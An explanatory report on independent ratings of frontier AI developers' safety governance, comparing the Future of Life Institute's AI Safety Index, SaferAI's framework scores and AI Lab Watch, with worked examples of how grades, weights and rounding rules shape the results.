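# Independent ratings of frontier AI developers' governance and risk management

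## What is rated when an AI developer is rated

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. Since 2023, nonprofits, academics and private individuals have graded these companies on how they govern themselves and manage the risk that their models contribute to a catastrophe. The graders ask, for instance, whether a company tests its models for the ability to help with biological weapons, what it has promised to do if a test reveals a dangerous ability, and who inside the company can stop a release. They publish a letter grade or percentage for each company, but these ratings have no legal force.

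Three of these ratings get most of the attention. Stein-Perlman (2024) introduced AI Lab Watch on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 April 2024, in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, as an unfunded one-person project in which he listed what AI companies should do for safety and judged how far some of them were doing it. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, published its first ratings the same year. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, name regulators, investors, civil society groups and developers as intended users. The best known is probably the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition and aimed at both specialists and the general public. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, dates the first edition to November 2024.

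### Basic terms

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Definitions differ on how near. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Lawmakers tend to prefer definitions based on quantities they can look up. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, a company would become a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the heaviest duties would fall on firms with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, roughly five companies.

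The raters follow neither rule strictly. The Future of Life Institute kept DeepSeek in its 2026 edition although the company had no model in the top ten when the institute chose which companies to rate. SaferAI grades the companies that published a safety policy after pledging to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul, including smaller firms such as Cohere and Magic.

This field calls that policy a *safety framework*, meaning a developer's published account of how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve. A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, describing its tests, risks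 and safeguards. A company revises its framework from time to time and is supposed to issue a new card with each major release.

Most frameworks centre on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk unless the developer added new protections. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR surveyed, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then not deploy the model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and must apply security controls during development. How strict these rules are depends largely on how "meaningful" and "sufficiently" are interpreted. xAI set a numerical limit for its safeguards, requiring that a model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions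 on an internal biology and chemistry test before deployment. An outsider with the test results could check whether a model met that limit, although the limit itself may not be low enough.

A developer needs a *pause commitment*, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model until its safeguards are ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of them now made a pause depend on what competitors do.

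### Ratings, evaluations, audits, certificates and licences

A *rating*, or scorecard, is a published comparison in which an outside party scores or grades several developers on common criteria. METR's survey is close to a rating, but it only records which frameworks contain which elements and doesn't score anyone. People often confuse four other procedures with ratings.

| Procedure | Who does it | What they may inspect | What follows |
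|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | The developer, a contractor or a government institute | One model, usually through its ordinary interface | A measurement, which may show that the model has crossed a threshold |
| Rating | A nonprofit, an academic or an individual | Public material, plus whatever the company volunteers | Praise or embarrassment |
| Audit | An independent auditor | Confidential records, systems and staff | A report that others can rely on, up to a stated level of confidence |
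| Certification | An independent certifying body | Whatever it needs to check fixed requirements | A certificate that the company or product meets them |
| Licence | A public authority | Whatever the law opens to it | Permission, without which the activity is illegal |

The most confusing term is "evaluation", which Brundage and colleagues use for any activity that measures properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. A rating is an evaluation in that sense. A *model evaluation* is narrower and tests what a model can do or is inclined to do. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found safety problems this way, which developers then dealt with before release. Raters give credit for such tests, but they grade the company rather than the model, so a developer could earn a high mark for testing by running excellent tests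 on a dangerous model.

An *audit* differs from a rating mostly in access. Brundage and colleagues define an auditor as someone who checks a developer's claims against non-public information, such as model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. They propose four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. The best current practice in AI reaches level one. At level four, which nobody can yet achieve, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. A rater takes far more on trust than an auditor does. The Future of Life Institute, for example, acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and must assume that their official reports are truthful.

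*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" differently. It applies the word only to examinations of the technology, not to reviews of the process behind it, and uses "assurance" as the broader term. The distinction will soon matter more because the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

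*Certification* requires a list of requirements set before the assessment begins. ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines it as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) uses the formal term "third-party attestation". A C+ from the Future of Life Institute is not a certification, because it doesn't show which requirements the company has met. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes for business buyers that the grades also don't certify how safely any individual model performs. Even a certificate carries no legal guarantee by itself, according to the ISO vocabulary reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*.

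A *licence* does have legal consequences, but current American bills differ on who would need one and for what. Under the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, a developer would need approval for each advanced model before releasing it, Hashim and colleagues write. The Ban Superintelligence Act would go further and require a permit to work on advanced AI at all. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that a new federal department would get complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, and that the worst offenders would face twenty years in prison. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, the assessor holds the licence. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes government-licensed verifiers with access to a very large developer's unredacted records at any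 time. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the US government already licenses the most powerful models in effect, through export controls and a nominally voluntary framework.

Ratings apply to companies, so they are most relevant to decisions about a company's permit and much less useful to an official deciding whether to approve a single model.

### Four things a rater can score

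A rater has to decide which of four things to score. *Disclosure* is what a developer publishes, *commitment* is what it promises, *practice* is what it does, and *outcome* is what results.

For example, the Future of Life Institute has several indicators for whistleblowing (an indicator, or criterion, is one item on which a rater judges a developer). One is whether outsiders can read the company's whistleblowing policy, which is disclosure. Another is how good the policy's protections are, which is commitment. A third, which is mostly about practice, is whether employees can raise safety worries without fear, judging by how leaders behave and what happened to people who tried. Meta's policy earned reasonable marks for quality, but the institute also found the company actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. An outcome measure would have to count the accidents that employees' warnings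 prevented, and no rater has a way to do that.

SaferAI scores only what developers commit to do. The first edition of its ratings considered everything public, including system cards and research papers, but Stelling and colleagues then restricted the ratings to developers' frameworks. Their main reason is that a research paper may describe something a company tried once and never did again, whereas a framework is a standing commitment. They acknowledge that a developer can promise a great deal and not follow through, and they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

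The Future of Life Institute tries to cover all four. It sorts its indicators into domains, groups that each receive one grade. Risk Assessment covers tests that companies have carried out, Safety Frameworks covers written policy, Information Sharing covers openness, and Current Harms covers results. The sorting is rough. Watermarking of AI output sits under Current Harms, although it is something a company does rather than a result. Signing the European Union's code of practice for AI models is surely a promise, but it counts under Information Sharing. Current Harms also relies on benchmarks, standard tests of how models behave, and a benchmark score is at best a forecast of harm. One of the institute's own reviewers objected that the domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute agrees that it probably understates the true extent.

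Disclosure limits everything else a rater can score. Without inside access, a rater learns about a company's practices mainly from what the company publishes, with some help from journalists and the occasional whistleblower. The institute admits that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. For the same reason, it does not try to assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, although this is one of the most important practices.

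### An invented company

Suppose a rater scores three competing AI developers, all hypothetical, on a scale of one to ten. Halden has published a long, firm safety framework with clear thresholds and an unconditional commitment to pause, but almost nothing else. It has released no system cards, test results or survey responses. It has had no known accidents in the past three years. Ostrey publishes nearly everything, makes cautious commitments, and had one serious incident last year. Lindmar is middling in all these respects.

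| Thing scored | Halden | Ostrey | Lindmar | Halden's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 2 | 9 | 5 | Last |
| Commitment | 9 | 5 | 6 | First |
| Practice | No evidence | 7 | 5 | Unknown |
| Outcome | 10 | 4 | 8 | First |

Halden ranks best or worst depending on the row. Averaging the rows does not help much, because the result depends on how the rater treats Halden's empty cell. If the rater counts silence as zero, Halden averages 5.25, behind Lindmar at 6 and Ostrey at 6.25. If the rater leaves the cell out, Halden averages 7 and comes first. Both rules are defensible, because the first gives companies a reason to publish and the second avoids inventing a fact.

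Now suppose an inspector with inside access gives Halden's practice, which outside raters cannot see, a mark of *x*. Halden's average is then (21 + *x*)/4, so it leads the table if *x* is above 4 and comes last if *x* is below 3.

The clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than a score of ten suggests. A company with a 5% chance of a serious accident each year will get through three years without one about 86% of the time. For a company with a 1% chance, the figure is about 97%. Three years without an accident therefore do little to distinguish a company from one with five times the risk. Halden also publishes so little that it may have had a serious accident nobody outside the company has heard about.

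A reader who ranks Halden wrongly loses little, because a private grade binds nobody. If a public authority used the same grade to decide whether to license Halden, a wrong grade could lead it to shut down a careful company or license a careless one to build systems capable of killing a great many people.

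## Grading by expert panel in the FLI AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute leaves most of the choices that decided Halden's rank to a panel of outside experts. Its staff collect the evidence, and the experts read it, decide for themselves what matters most, and grade each company in each domain. The institute then averages the grades, and the letter grades that newspapers report depend a good deal on how it rounds those averages.

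### How a company gets its grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute chose companies mainly from Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, using the 11 April 2026 standings. It also considered whether each company was still investing in frontier systems and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The nine companies chosen were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

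Staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Share of overall score per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, testing by outsiders before release | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, record of incidents, military use | 1.9% |
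| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | 4.2% |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, signed pledges, lobbying | 1.7% |

The shares assume that reviewers weight all the indicators in a domain equally, which they don't have to do. On that assumption, a company's legal structure counts two and a half times as much as its record on AI legislation. The four Safety Frameworks indicators come from SaferAI, but the institute's own panel grades companies on them.

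Most of the evidence is public: system cards, research papers, policies, benchmark results, interviews and press reports. To fill the gaps, the institute emailed the companies a survey on 20 April. The institute says the survey has 35 questions, but the four parts in its table of contents add up to 34, with 16 on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on how the company uses its models internally, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. This time the institute also asked about financial and governance ties between companies and their outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey.

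On 3 June the institute gave everything to seven reviewers. Six are academics: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains closest to their expertise.

The grading sheets give a short written scale for each domain. In Governance and Accountability, for example, a company deserves a B if it has defined roles and accountability with minor gaps, a D if its roles are vague and it offers few channels for reporting problems, and an F if it has no credible framework. These are absolute standards, so in principle all nine companies could get an A. The sheets also summarise Chinese regulation, the EU's code of practice and new state laws in California, New York and Illinois, but only as background.

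There are no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could grade governance mostly on legal structure and another mostly on how the company has treated employees who complained. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, averages them across reviewers to get each domain score, and averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

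The Future of Life Institute doesn't publish how many people graded each domain, but the Winter 2025 scores allow a good guess. That edition required at least three graders per domain and printed domain scores to two decimals. Each letter grade is worth a number with one decimal, so an average of three grades always has 0, 3 or 7 as its second decimal. All eight Current Harms scores fit this pattern (for example, 2.43, 1.77, 2.10 and 0.57), which would be unlikely if more than three people had graded the domain. The Governance scores all have an even second decimal, which fits five graders.

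### What the reviewers saw on whistleblowing

One of the four Governance and Accountability indicators is the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy, which the Future of Life Institute assessed in unusual detail. Its staff scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Most of the items came from an ISO standard, the ICC's guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and a few were added for AI.

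Eight items concern access and reporting channels, such as whether an employee can correspond with the investigators anonymously. Seven concern protection from retaliation, five concern how investigations are conducted, and five concern how the system is maintained, such as through staff training and outside certification. The last four are specific to AI, including whether the policy protects an employee who reports that the company deceived its outside evaluators.

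| Group of items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and access (8) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protections (7) | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations (5) | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Upkeep of the system (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific (4) | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their policies, so the staff could read them. The staff relied on survey answers for Google, and on survey answers and a public harassment policy for Meta. xAI had not answered this edition's survey, so they reused its answers from the previous edition.

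The individual items are more informative than the averages. OpenAI got full marks, and Anthropic got zero, for acknowledging a report within seven days and for telling the employee within three months what action the company had taken. Anthropic was the only company with full marks for anonymous two-way communication, for which OpenAI, Google and Meta got zero. No company got any marks for checking for retaliation in the year after an investigation.

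The staff gave no points where they had no information, which is the harsher of the two ways to treat Halden's empty cell. The table also seems to contain an error, because Google has ten points on each of the four AI-specific items but only nine for the group. With ten, its overall score would be about 5.8, above Anthropic's.

The error has little effect because no formula converts the score into a grade. Each reviewer sees the score alongside three other sets of evidence and then picks one letter for the whole domain.

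The first of these covers legal structure. Anthropic's entry describes a public benefit corporation and a trust whose five members have no financial stake and will eventually choose most of the board. OpenAI's entry describes a nonprofit foundation that controls a public benefit corporation. The entry for six of the nine companies is essentially just "for-profit company".

The other two sets cover how open the policy is and how companies treated people who spoke up. OpenAI fired executive Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, though the company cited sexual discrimination as the reason. Meta went to arbitration against former director Sarah Wynn-Williams, who now faces a $50,000 fine each time she promotes her memoir or disparages the company. Two employees took Google to British employment tribunals over alleged retaliation or unfair dismissal,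 and a judge dismissed one of the cases.

The results show how much discretion the reviewers have. Google's whistleblowing policy outscored OpenAI's, but Google DeepMind got a C- for governance and OpenAI a C. Alibaba's whistleblowing policy scored half as much as xAI's, but Alibaba got a D- and xAI an F, even though the sheet records that Alibaba dismissed an employee in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. Perhaps the reviewers were more concerned about xAI's legal history. The company gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024 but continued to claim it in court.

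The reviewers had almost nothing to read about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and they disagreed about how to interpret this. Some found too little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were also no reported cases of retaliation. All three companies got an F.

### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
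|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
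| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The companies did best in Information Sharing, where none failed, and worst in Existential Safety, where six of the nine failed. This is roughly what one would expect, because a company can publish a document quickly, but nobody yet has a convincing plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people.

In Existential Safety, the reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy. These three scored above the rest mainly because they publish more safety research and support outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, arguing that detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. This is a fair objection to a plan that contains nothing else, but it seems too hasty as an objection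 to the research, since a company that detects a problem can decline to release the model.

The leading companies in Risk Assessment run tests on versions of their models that will comply with any request, which gives a better idea of what a model could do in the wrong hands. They also employ outside testers and pay people who find flaws. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks. xAI's testing had "gaping holes", including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research.

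No company ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. These trials compare how well people do at a dangerous task with and without the AI's help, so they provide about the most direct evidence available on whether a model would help a terrorist. Almost no company arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time, and testing completed that late cannot prevent accidents during the earlier internal use.

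Only five companies have published a safety framework. The reviewers considered Anthropic's the most detailed and gave it a B-, but criticised the company for weakening its commitment to pause. They faulted OpenAI because its leadership can override its safety advisory group, and Google DeepMind because it is unclear who has the authority to stop a release. Z.ai and Alibaba have no framework but got a D- each, with some credit for signing pledges and having dedicated safety teams. The domain is supposed to be about published frameworks, so a stricter grader would have failed them.

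Current Harms produced the most unusual ranking. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, ahead of Meta, largely because Alibaba did better than expected on safety benchmarks and Meta has a poor record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding. xAI failed after reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. Reviewers also considered lawsuits that blame OpenAI's and Google's products for suicides and self-harm. These are allegations, and a company with more users will probably face more of them, so it is hard to know how much they should lower a grade.

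In Information Sharing, Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a full description of how the models should behave. OpenAI published only the description. Reviewers marked down OpenAI and Google DeepMind for their stances on AI safety laws. OpenAI opposed California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, and reversed its position on legislation in Illinois within a month.

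### From scores to letters

The institute uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a D- 0.7 and an F zero. It does not explain how it turns an average back into a letter, but the published grades are consistent with rounding down. Anthropic, for example, got a C+ with a score of 2.66, which is far closer to a B-.

In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute printed a score beside each of its 48 domain grades, which lets readers check how scores were converted to grades. Rounding down reproduces all 48 grades, while rounding to the nearest grade gets at least 21 wrong. The overall scores in that edition are plain averages of the domain scores, consistent with the stated method. For example, Anthropic's six domain scores add up to 16.04, for an average of 2.67.

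The Summer 2026 edition gives only letter grades for the domains, but these are enough to check how the institute rounded scores. If it had rounded to the nearest grade, Meta's six domain scores could have averaged at most 1.26, which is below the published average of 1.32. If it rounded down, the average could be anywhere between 1.05 and 1.47.

OpenAI's grade is the one exception, and it looks like a mistake. Its score of 2.28 is listed as a C in the report's table, the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but as a C+ in the report's results chapter. Rounding down gives a C, and Google DeepMind also got a C for a 2.28 in Information Sharing in the previous edition.

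The choice of rule changes six of the nine overall grades.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

If scores were rounded to the nearest grade, only Mistral would fail, and only narrowly, because the halfway point between an F and a D- is 0.35. The institute's announcement that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, therefore depends on rounding down, a rule the institute never states. Rounding down is reasonable, but it makes an F cover every score from 0 to just under 0.7, about twice the range of any other grade below an A+, so a company can improve a lot and still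 get an F.

The letter grades also exaggerate small changes in score and hide larger ones. Between the last two editions, OpenAI dropped a grade when its score fell by 0.03, while Google DeepMind kept its C even though its score fell by 0.07.

A single reviewer can change a company's overall letter grade. If three people grade a domain, as they probably did for Current Harms in Winter 2025, and one of them raises a company by a full letter, its domain score goes up by a third of a point and its overall score by an eighteenth, or about 0.056. In Summer 2026 this would have been enough to raise Anthropic to a B-, OpenAI to a C+ or xAI to a D-. The gaps between the top three companies, Meta and the rest are much too large for one reviewer to erase, so I would trust these tiers far more than the letter grades.

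The equal weighting of domains also affects the grades. If Existential Safety had counted for half of the total in Winter 2025, Anthropic's score would have been 2.09 instead of 2.67, and its grade would have been a C instead of a C+.

### Changes between editions

The first edition, in late 2024, had seven reviewers and covered six companies. For the second, the Future of Life Institute revised its indicators, shortened the survey and focused it on subjects where companies publish little, so grades are easiest to compare from Summer 2025 onwards. In early December 2026, the institute's home page still listed Summer 2026 as the current edition.

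| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
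| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Survey answers | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

The order of the top three has not changed, and Anthropic's score has barely moved. The rankings below them have changed more. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because only 0.07 points separated those places in Winter 2025.

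Some of the grade changes clearly reflect changes at the companies. Meta published a fuller safety framework and ran more tests, and its grades rose in both domains. Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in early 2026, and its governance grade rose from a B- to a B. The scandal over Grok's images was also real, but it can't explain much of the fall in xAI's score, because xAI already had an F in Current Harms. The score fell because xAI did worse in four of the other five domains.

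Other changes in grades come from changes to the indicators. In Summer 2025, lobbying was one of five indicators in Governance and Accountability. By Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute had moved it to Information Sharing, where it was one of ten, so its share of the overall score halved if reviewers weighted indicators equally. Governance grades then rose for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all opposed AI safety bills, and fell from A- to B- for Anthropic, which had supported one. Google DeepMind's Information Sharing grade fell from B to C. The move probably explains part of these shifts, but in the same months OpenAI also restructured and Google DeepMind described its whistleblowing policy to the institute for the first time.

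In 2026, the Future of Life Institute added two indicators to the Current Harms domain, one on major incidents and one on military use, with mixed effects on grades. Meta's fall from a D+ to a D- is consistent with the new attention to incidents. Reviewers explicitly weighed the evidence on military use only for Anthropic, whose grade in the domain still rose.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind began answering the index's survey in Winter 2025, and Meta did so in Summer 2026. Each company's score rose in the edition in which it began answering. xAI stopped answering in Summer 2026, and its score fell. Four cases are weak evidence that answering raises scores, especially since Anthropic gained only 0.03, but the index's method tends to favor companies that answer. Their answers give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, and answering the survey is itself one of the indicators.

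The panel's influence on scores is the hardest to isolate. DeepSeek's score, for example, went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 within a year. In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute admitted that its method was rather Western-centric and might disadvantage Chinese companies. For the next edition it gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, and Sharon Li and the Beijing-based Yi Zeng joined the panel. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's scores both rose by at least half a point, plausibly more because the reviewers understood the companies differently than because the companies had changed.

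That cannot account for the fall in Summer 2026, when the explanation was still in the sheets and Zeng was still on the panel. DeepSeek's governance grade, for example, fell from a D in Winter 2025 to an F in Summer 2026. It had no public whistleblowing policy in either edition, the four indicators were the same, and no case of retaliation had been reported. Between the two editions, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left the panel and Robert Trager joined. The new panel may have been stricter, or the reviewers who stayed may have become less patient.

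Anthropic's grades for Risk Assessment are similarly puzzling. In Summer 2025 the panel praised it as the only company to have run a human uplift trial, and gave it 2.5. By Winter 2025 Anthropic had stopped running such trials for its latest model, which the institute listed as a deterioration, yet its score rose to 3.18. In Summer 2026 it again had no trial, and its grade fell to a C+. Its other tests may have improved and then failed to keep up with more dangerous models. A reviewer could reasonably demand more of a company whose models can do more, but the standard would then not be quite as absolute as the institute describes.

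The institute could settle much of this by publishing the individual grades without names, but in a way that lets outsiders follow each reviewer from one edition to the next. Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell have served on all three of these panels. Outsiders could then compare the grades that the same person gave the same company in the same domain, and changes in the panel would not affect the comparison.

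## Scoring written commitments in SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI's ratings rely less on judgment than the Future of Life Institute's do. Its researchers score each company's safety framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria and combine the scores using published weights. Anyone can redo the calculations, see which commitments earned which points, and find the several mistakes the ratings contain.

### The model behind the criteria

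Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, and five colleagues described the model behind the ratings in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). It combines established practices from other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, with what AI companies already do. Each of its four components counts for a quarter of a company's score.

*Risk identification* means working out what could go wrong. A company should cover known dangers, search for new ones, and write risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. *Risk analysis and evaluation* means deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to tell when a system is about to exceed it. *Risk treatment* covers protections, including security for model weights and safeguards against misuse. *Risk governance* covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and who checks that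 the company follows its own rules.

Risk analysis uses three technical terms. A *risk tolerance* is the most risk that a company will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, usually a model's score on a test of a dangerous ability. A *key control indicator* is a measurable proxy for how well the protections work, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The company sets a threshold for each indicator. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, or the company pauses.

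Suppose a company adopts the $500 million tolerance for cyberattacks (the other numbers here are invented). It estimates that a model able to solve 60% of a set of professional hacking exercises would create a 4% yearly chance of such an attack if it helped anyone who asked. The company sets a rule that the safeguards on any model that solves 60% of the exercises may let through at most 5% of harmful requests. If the risk falls in proportion to the share of harmful requests let through, the remaining chance is 4% × 5%, or 0.2% per year, which is well below the tolerance.

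But the danger may not fall in proportion. An attacker who makes twenty independent attempts against safeguards that fail 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once. If every attacker were that persistent, the remaining risk would be about 2.6% per year, well above the tolerance. How well a pair of thresholds limits risk therefore depends on the risk model behind it. SaferAI separately scores whether companies justify their pairs, and none scores above 50%.

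### How a framework gets its marks

SaferAI gives marks of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% for partial coverage, 50% for moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because SaferAI wants to separate companies that ignore a subject from those that barely mention it.

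SaferAI gives lower marks for discretionary wording such as "we may consider" than for firm commitments such as "we will", because outsiders can only check whether a company kept a commitment if the company clearly made it. Google DeepMind, for example, used to say that it would update the safety argument for a deployed model through further testing. In version 3.0 of its framework, it said only that it may do so if monitoring shows a need, and SaferAI lowered its mark.

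One researcher marked the first three components and another marked governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. Stelling and colleagues publish more than 100,000 words of reasons, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement, covering 780 pairs of company and criterion. This is far more open than the Future of Life Institute's confidential grades. But the reviewers started from someone else's marks, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a new team would reach the same marks. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. For a criterion of average weight, that difference changes the overall score by about 0.4 points.

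The weights vary widely and reflect the researchers' own view of what matters. Multiplying them down the tree gives each criterion's share of the total.

| Criterion | Share of overall score |
|---|---|
| Covers the main risks described in the literature | 5.0% |
| Promises to halt development if safeguards fall short | 3.25% |
| Has an internal audit function involved in AI | 2.5% |
| Has an oversight body outside the board of directors | 2.5% |
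| Has an executive risk officer | 0.8% |
| Promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0.2% |

Some of these weights are hard to defend. Outside evaluation is worth little if the company can edit the report, but a promise not to edit it counts only about one twenty-seventh as much as covering the known risks.

### Working through one branch

The Future of Life Institute published a sheet in July 2025 that shows the arithmetic behind risk identification scores based on SaferAI's criteria. It lists marks for five companies, including Anthropic and Meta.

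| Group and its weight | Criterion and its weight in the group | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks, 40% | Covers risks in the literature, 50% | 50% | 25% |
| | Justifies leaving risks out, 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Unknown risks, 20% | Five criteria on open-ended testing | 0% | 0% |
| Risk modelling, 40% | Publishes models for all identified risks, 40% | 50% | 90% |
| | Defines its method precisely, 28% | 50% | 75% |
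| | Uses findings from adversarial testing, 6% | 10% | 10% |
| | Prioritises severe and probable risks, 6% | 25% | 25% |
| | Has outsiders validate the models, 20% | 25% | 50% |

Anthropic gets (50 + 10)/2 = 30% for known risks, zero for unknown risks, and 20 + 14 + 0.6 + 1.5 + 5 = 41.1% for risk modelling. Its risk identification score is therefore 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 41.1, or 28%. Risk identification is a quarter of the total, so this contributes about seven points to Anthropic's overall score.

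Meta scores only 12.5% for known risks but 69.1% for risk modelling, which gives it a weighted average of 33%, the highest of the five companies. It ranks above Anthropic because it analysed its chosen risks carefully, even though it covered fewer of them. Weighted averaging lets good work in one area make up for a serious gap in another.

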